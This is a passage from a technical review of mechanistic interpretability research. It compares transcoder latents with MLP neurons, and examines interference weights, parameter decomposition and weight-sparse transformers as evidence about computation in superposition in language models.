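Neuron features don't account for a high share of activations in every transcoder. Across 13 public transcoders, with a threshold of 0.7, they made up between 14% and 59% of active latents on average over the second half of the layers. The share also depends on the training method. On the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for 64% of activations in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and 20% in a TopK transcoder of the same width, although part of the gap comes from the stricter threshold of 0.7 used for the TopK transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski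 widened the TopK transcoder from 32,768 to 1,048,576 latents, this share fell from 25% to 13%.

On the other hand, a wide enough transcoder has latents for nearly all the neurons. In the narrowest TopK transcoder, 78% of the neurons have at least one latent that writes along their output direction. That share rises to 93% with 262,144 latents and is still 93% with a million, although the number of live latents more than tripled over that last step. The neurons are thus one set of units whose recovery levels off as the dictionary widens.

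A neuron feature usually fires on only a subset of the tokens its neuron fires on, and in the median case about a third as often. The neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly when a latent fires if the latent's input and output directions are both close to the neuron's, but much less well if they share the output direction and the encoder similarity is below 0.5. Matching output directions, as Ye and colleagues did, is therefore not enough to show that a latent and a neuron respond to the same inputs.

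Neuron features are rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of active latents rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the middle of the model. In attribution graphs for this model, they make up about 60% of the latents in the last third of the layers, and about the same share of the most influential latents. In the first third, they make up 25% of the latents but 13% of the most influential ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski connect this with Gurnee and colleagues, who found signs of superposition in early layers. If this connection holds, an early layer is a better place to look for surplus functions than the late layers where most of these comparisons were made. But the early-layer figures also depend on how the transcoder was initialised and trained, so the transcoders may instead have failed to find the early neurons.

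### Neurons and latents that do addition

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. These neurons respond periodically to the numbers and write into a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Setting them to zero lowers the model's accuracy on addition from about 94% to 24%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that write into the same subspace in three transcoders for this layer. They found 48 such latents in a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 87 in a wider one of the same family with 131,072, and 50 in their own TopK transcoder with 262,144. The layer's number of neurons is fixed, so the difference between 48 and 87 comes from the transcoders.

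Of the 87 latents, 63 write in nearly the same direction as one of the 28 neurons and respond to pairs of numbers in a similar pattern. The other 24 resemble the neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the latents' contributions from the layer's output and measured accuracy again.

| Latents removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 that match a neuron | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

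Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But in the bottom row, removing the 24 along with the 63 lowers accuracy by another 45 points, which does not fit this view well. Only 10 of the 24 are active on addition prompts, so these ten must matter once the 63 are gone. Perhaps either group alone is enough for the model. The activations of these latents can be predicted from the neurons, but only by using all 28 together. This could mean either that the latents tile a curve that the neurons represent jointly or that the latents stand for real functions spread over many neurons.

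### Comparing the Jacobians

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, separately for neuron features and for the other latents. Each neuron contributes to the layer's Jacobian the matrix formed from its output direction and its gradient:

J_MLP = Σ W_down,i (∇a_i)ᵀ

The sum runs over all 10,240 neurons of the layer. For the transcoder, it runs only over the latents active on that token, each with its decoder vector d and encoder vector e:

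J_transcoder = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

Because this is a sum, one can take it over only the neuron features or only the remaining latents and compare each partial sum with J_MLP. The scores below are averages over tokens.

For the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone. For the remaining latents, it was about 0.05 in the main experiment and about 0.1 in a wider set of transcoders. Even 0.05 is far above chance, since a random matrix of the same form would typically score about 0.0004 in 2,560 dimensions. But adding these latents to the neuron features did not increase the transcoder's alignment with the layer.

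A score of 0.3 is better than it looks, because a transcoder with 47 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 47 and can't match all the directions in which the layer responds. If the layer responded equally strongly along 2,560 independent directions, the best possible score would be √(47/2,560), or about 0.14. Real layers respond more strongly along some directions than others, which raises this limit. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the limit for each layer and found that keeping only the most active neurons achieves most of it. The transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than this baseline, which needs no additional training.

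This is probably the strongest evidence that the surplus latents don't describe what the layer computes. But computation in superposition would lead to a similar result, as Olah argued, because shared neurons add many small singular values to the layer's Jacobian.

In the simplified 50-neuron network, with five neurons per function and ten functions per neuron, a latent that reads and writes only the active function had an alignment of 0.22 with the layer. A latent that copies one of the five active neurons contributes a ten-by-ten block of ones, whose length is 10. The layer's Jacobian has a length of √520, and its entries inside this block add up to 104. The alignment is

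104 / (10 × √520) ≈ 0.46

The copy of a neuron scores twice as high as the correct latent. Five copies, one for each active neuron, would reproduce the Jacobian exactly. So this measure would rank the neuron features first even in a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons. The remaining latents would have low alignment whether they were artifacts or functions in superposition.

Retraining helps to separate the two explanations. The many TopK latents that don't recur look more like artifacts, but tens of thousands of JumpReLU latents recur without matching a neuron, and these are harder to dismiss as artifacts.

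### Latents that combine a few neurons

The clearest example of a latent that may represent a function in superposition comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and none of them is a dedicated detector for red:

- Neuron 5039 is active on "red", but also on "transparent" and words to do with visibility.
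- Neuron 7405 is active on many colour words and on the word "color" itself.
- Neuron 10102 is active on words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders has several latents whose strongest examples all contain the word "red". Two of these aren't neuron features, and each writes in a direction close to a combination of neurons. For one of them, the combination is

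0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

The combination of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the other latent, the similarity is 0.78 with four neurons and 0.58 with one. The best four of 10,240 unrelated directions would reach only about 0.15, so the match is not a coincidence.

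This is much like what we would expect from shared neurons, where each neuron has several uses and their overlap singles out one meaning. But the two latents for "red" draw on nearly the same neurons, so they look like a split feature and may count as only one function. Also, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer had no such latents in its graph for this prompt, only neuron features for the three neurons. Finally, nobody has run the interaction test here, so the layer might be adding up signals for "red" and "colour" that were already in its input, with the transcoder supplying the threshold.

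Some evidence suggests that such combinations are common. On tokens where a latent of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder is active, the neuron whose weights are closest to the latent's is among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time. At least one of the next three closest is among them 75% of the time. The rates expected by chance are about 1% and 4%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built this relationship into a transcoder. Each signed neuron has 16 latents, 327,680 in all, and a latent can be active only if its neuron is among the most active on that token. With 32 active latents per token, the FVU was 0.221, higher than the 0.195 of an ordinary transcoder with 262,144 latents, but the KL was slightly lower, at 1.15 against 1.29. A transcoder with 32 latents per neuron can therefore work nearly as well as an ordinary one when each latent is active on only some of the tokens where one neuron is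 active.

Whether those occasions are different functions depends on what the latents write. If a neuron's 16 latents all write in the neuron's output direction, they describe 16 kinds of input to which the layer responds in the same way. A function that five neurons carry equally would have a similarity of about 0.45 with the output direction of each. In the new transcoder, latents with a similarity above 0.6 to a neuron account for 63% of activations, which favours splitting for most of the activity. However, more than half of the latents have a similarity below 0.6.

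This leaves out functions that are spread across many neurons. In the random-subset layer, about 26 neurons carry each AND, and the output for one AND would have a similarity of about 0.2 with the direction of each of those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at strong activations and say they have no way to describe combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. They doubt that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among the neurons of a single layer and are uncertain what their results imply for computation in superposition.

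### Cross-layer transcoders and mixture-of-experts models

In two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the closer a latent's encoder was to a neuron, the less the latent wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Latents unlike any neuron typically had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in later layers. This fits the finding by Lange and colleagues that cross-layer transcoders can merge steps that the model keeps separate. But both transcoders are narrow, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents per layer, so the result may not hold for wide ones.

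Mixture-of-experts models change the comparison because their layers have many more neurons. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which has 256 groups of neurons and runs 8 of them on each token, has 131,584 neurons in total. A transcoder with 262,144 latents has about two per neuron, or one for each sign of the neuron's activation, so its width would not be evidence of superposition.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such a transcoder on this model, and only 16% of its latents were neuron features. They covered about a quarter of the neurons. When the latents were initialized to the neurons' own directions, the figures rose to 31% and 44%. So even a dictionary with room for every neuron and no surplus latents misses most neurons, and most of its latents match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse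 Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Tigges and colleagues, reports that a related model, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, computes with sparse sets of neurons, and that short descriptions of the neurons predict their strong activations.

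## Evidence from the model's weights

The number of live latents in a transcoder depends on the width and sparsity chosen for it, but the model's own weights do not. If an MLP layer compresses a larger, sparser network, the compression should leave traces in the weights, and researchers have found ways to look for them without counting latents.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Suppose a large network has 100 features in one layer and 100 in the next, and each feature only has to pass its value to its counterpart. This takes 100 connections of strength 1. A smaller network has to do the same job with only 20 dimensions between the two layers, so it writes each feature along one direction in this space and reads it back along another. The connection between any input feature and any output feature is then the dot product of a write direction and a read direction. This gives the small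 network 10,000 connections, although the task requires only 100. Researchers call these dot products virtual weights because the network stores only the directions.

The 9,900 unwanted connections can't all be zero, because the table of virtual weights has rank at most 20, while the table for the large network has rank 100. If the wanted connections all have strength 1, the unwanted ones have a root-mean-square strength of at least 0.2, by the formula for minimum overlap. The small network can still work despite these interference weights when few features are active at once, because a ReLU with a negative bias removes small spurious signals.

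Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network of this size, with each feature active 2% of the time. They offer two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight in the large network, so calculating it requires knowing the large network. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't increase the loss. When they trained the network twice from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

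In a language model, interference weights can be as large as useful ones, so one can't simply ignore the small weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated table of ideal weights, but it did not last when they trained the network to convergence. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

In both networks, the bottleneck is a linear map, and each output has its own ReLU. The experiments therefore show what happens when features have to pass through a narrow residual stream. They don't show whether an MLP layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

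### Removing single connections from a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 256 residual dimensions, 1,024 ReLU neurons and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every direct path between two units is a fixed product of matrices. To write out the paths into and out of the MLP layer, they replaced it with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and added the transcoder's error back. This gave them 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and predictions, more than 100 times the model's parameter count.

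They measured each weight's helpfulness and effectiveness. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far removing the weight shifts the model's predictions, for better or worse.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the predictions favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token.

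Both helpful and harmful weights were found at every size. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful and promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a latent that responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, the largest weights are on Arabic script and are ineffective and harmful. Judging a latent's role by its largest weights would therefore be misleading for the second latent, though not for the first.

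Effectiveness was a better guide. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and within each type of path the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07.

The remaining network was still far from sparse. Thirty percent of the virtual weights is 99 million, 34 times the model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly equal to that parameter count, performance fell sharply. In a random sample, about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, but 2.4% of all the virtual weights would still be 8 million.

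Virtual weights are not independent of each other, so these numbers don't necessarily show that the small model emulates a much larger one. A latent that writes along a single "French" direction can raise the predictions for a thousand French tokens, which gives it a thousand helpful virtual weights even though the model has stored only one direction. Turner and colleagues suggest that the same model might look much sparser in a different basis, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech.

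The study defines interference through the residual stream. The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" runs from the token's embedding to the prediction without passing through the MLP layer. The paths that involve the layer start or end at transcoder latents, so any interference among the neurons is part of the latents or of the error term, which the measurements leave out. The study therefore gives good evidence of superposition in a trained model's residual stream, but does not settle the question about neurons.

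One could make the same measurement inside the layer by following connections from an input feature, through the neurons, to an output feature. In the 50-neuron network that computes 100 ReLUs, these connections would show the leakage between functions that share neurons. However, this requires a list of the layer's input and output features, and nobody has a reliable one for a language model.

### Weight matrices as sums of removable parts

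Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which also introduced the compressed-computation task, set out the approach on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a whole language model at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

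W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each part, or component, reads its input along v_c and writes along u_c. Bushnaq and colleagues call these subcomponents and group some of them into larger components. A transcoder latent also has a read vector and a write vector, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be described in the same notation. But the components of a matrix must add up to the model's actual weights, apart from a small remainder, and they have no thresholds of their own, so the neurons are still the only nonlinear steps in the MLP layer. A transcoder can have any number of latents, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out, and each latent adds its own nonlinearity.

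A second network, trained alongside the components, estimates how important each one is on a given token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values towards zero. It also requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant components is removed, wholly or partly. There are far too many combinations to check, so training tries some at random and searches for others that change the predictions most.

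Bushnaq and colleagues expect this requirement to prevent feature splitting. The example of the twelve months shows why. If a weight matrix copies points in a plane, two components, one per coordinate, add up to it exactly. A decomposition that split the plane by month could instead use a component u_j u_jᵀ for each month's direction u_j. Six components would cover all twelve months, because a component without a threshold also works for the opposite month. On the input u_k, the component for month k produces the right output by itself, so the decomposition could mark the other five as unimportant.

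Training, however, may now leave any of those five switched on. If one neighbouring month is on, the output is 1.8 times the correct length and points 14 degrees away from the right direction. If all six are on, it is three times the correct length. Dividing each of the six by three would make them add up to the copying matrix, but then five of them would be necessary on every input instead of two. A transcoder avoids this problem because its latents have thresholds and the usual loss doesn't depend on what would happen if a silent latent switched on.

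The same argument applies to sparse features that a layer only passes on. Suppose 262,144 features, in random directions of a 2,560-dimensional space, each had a full-strength copying component. With all the components on, the output would be about 100 times too long. Parameter decomposition should therefore describe a copying layer with few components, however many features pass through it.

### Live components and neurons

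Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, 768 residual dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. They started with 38,912 components across its 24 weight matrices. At the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 components per token. The table counts the live components in each layer's four attention matrices and two MLP matrices.

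| Layer | Live components, all six matrices | MLP neurons | Live components per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 3,072 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 848 | 3,072 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 3,072 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 3,072 | 1.13 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 12,288 | 0.81 |

In layer 1, attention accounts for 386 of the 848 live components, leaving about 462 for the two MLP matrices, or one for every seven neurons. But Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of this layer is somewhat pathological, so it may not be typical.

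Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available components, up to about 156,000. The number of live components stayed roughly constant, as did sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model had more live latents at a width of 32,000 than at 4,000. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions of these latents and concluded that the wider transcoders were splitting features, not finding new ones.

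The comparison on accuracy is less clear, because the components had no consistent lead over transcoders when the two were trained with matched objectives. When the components were trained to preserve the model's predictions and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, replacing all four MLP layers at once with components raised the model's loss less than replacing them with transcoders with the same number of active units. This held for three ways of counting active units. In a test where a language model picked the odd one out among text excerpts, the components were about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

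The decomposition also loses part of what the model does. With only the important components switched on, the loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model, which had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Removing the worst combination of supposedly unimportant components found in 20 search steps shifted the model's predictions by 0.83 nats, and the worst found in 320 steps shifted them by 40 nats. Some of the components classified as unimportant therefore matter, at least together, and the count may miss rare functions.

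### Functions that a component count can miss

This model has fewer live components than neurons, so the result provides no evidence that the MLP layer computes more functions than it has neurons. This weakens the inference from transcoder width, because the components come from a method designed to avoid splitting, applied to the same model. The result is weaker evidence about computation in superposition itself, because a component is not necessarily one function.

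The input matrix can have far fewer components than the layer computes functions. In the random-subset layer, each input feature feeds its own set of neurons, so the matrix splits into one component per feature. It therefore has 1,000 components, although the layer has 10,240 neurons and computes 499,500 ANDs. The output matrix is more informative, because every AND with its own output direction needs a component that reads from its 26 or so neurons. We would therefore expect a layer that computes in superposition to have more live output components than neurons. Layers 1 and 2 of the Goodfire model can't have that many, because each has fewer live components across all its matrices than it has neurons. Layers 0 and 3 have enough live components in total, but only if nearly all of them belong to the MLP's output matrix.

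Components can also merge. If two of them write in the same direction, their sum is a single component whose read vector is the sum of their read vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a hand-built network that runs 64 small circuits, one at a time, in layers of 21 neurons. The circuits form groups of eight that share neurons, and the pressure towards few important components does not favour separating the eight. The researchers therefore added a penalty that rises faster for components that are important on many tokens, but they still saw signs of merging. Some components seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. One in the output matrix of layer 0 responded to female names and words about women but also to other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

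Olah and colleagues give a simpler case. Two features that both need doubling can lie in opposite directions along one axis, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both. Parameter decomposition would probably find one component in this case, although the larger network being compressed would have two.

Requiring that unimportant components be removable may make superposition harder to find. Each leak between functions that share neurons is small enough to ignore, but a search for the worst combination can remove just the leaks that push the output the same way, so that their effects add up. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that requiring complete robustness to such searches would sometimes rule out valid decompositions, and they don't know how much robustness to require.

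They also examined whether the components of the MLP input matrices interact at the neurons. For each pair, they multiplied a measure of how much the two write to the same neurons by a measure of how often both are important, with large activations, on the same token. A component scores 1 with itself. In layer 0, most pairs scored far below 1, which makes it easier to understand the layer one component at a time. Many of the exceptions were pairs from the same group of components or pairs involving one of a few components that interact with nearly all the others.

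But the product can't show whether components share neurons. Two components that write to exactly the same neurons score 0 if they are never important together, and computation in superposition relies on this kind of sharing. Two components that are always important together also score 0 if they share no neurons. The first factor and the number of neurons each component writes to would be more informative about superposition than the product.

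### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also build the sparse network directly. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit had few connections, and then pruned them to isolate the circuit for a particular task. According to Turner and colleagues, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models offered a better trade-off between the two.

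We would expect this if dense models compress larger, sparser ones. A network that can't share its units would need more of them to do the same work, so it should lose capability at a fixed size and recover some of it as it grows. But larger models are generally more capable anyway, and forbidding most connections would probably also hurt a network that used no superposition. The sparse models were also trained separately, so they may have learned different algorithms from a dense model with the same loss. The experiments show that a transformer can work using small, readable circuits, but not that a dense MLP layer contains such circuits in compressed form.

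Drori repeated the experiment and found that the circuits, though small and interpretable, could be unfaithful to the sparse model's computation. He warns against judging the method only by loss and circuit size.

The Goodfire model is an example of this. It has to continue "The princess lost" with "her", and gives that word a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six components gave it 0.895, higher than the whole model's probability. But when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch other components back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. They needed a circuit of 150 components to keep it at 0.443 under the same kind of search. The six components were enough to produce the answer, but they left out most of what the model does to suppress other answers.

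A sparse network trained to imitate a particular dense layer would test the claim about neurons more directly, but it would be similar to a transcoder and raise the same doubts about mechanistic faithfulness.
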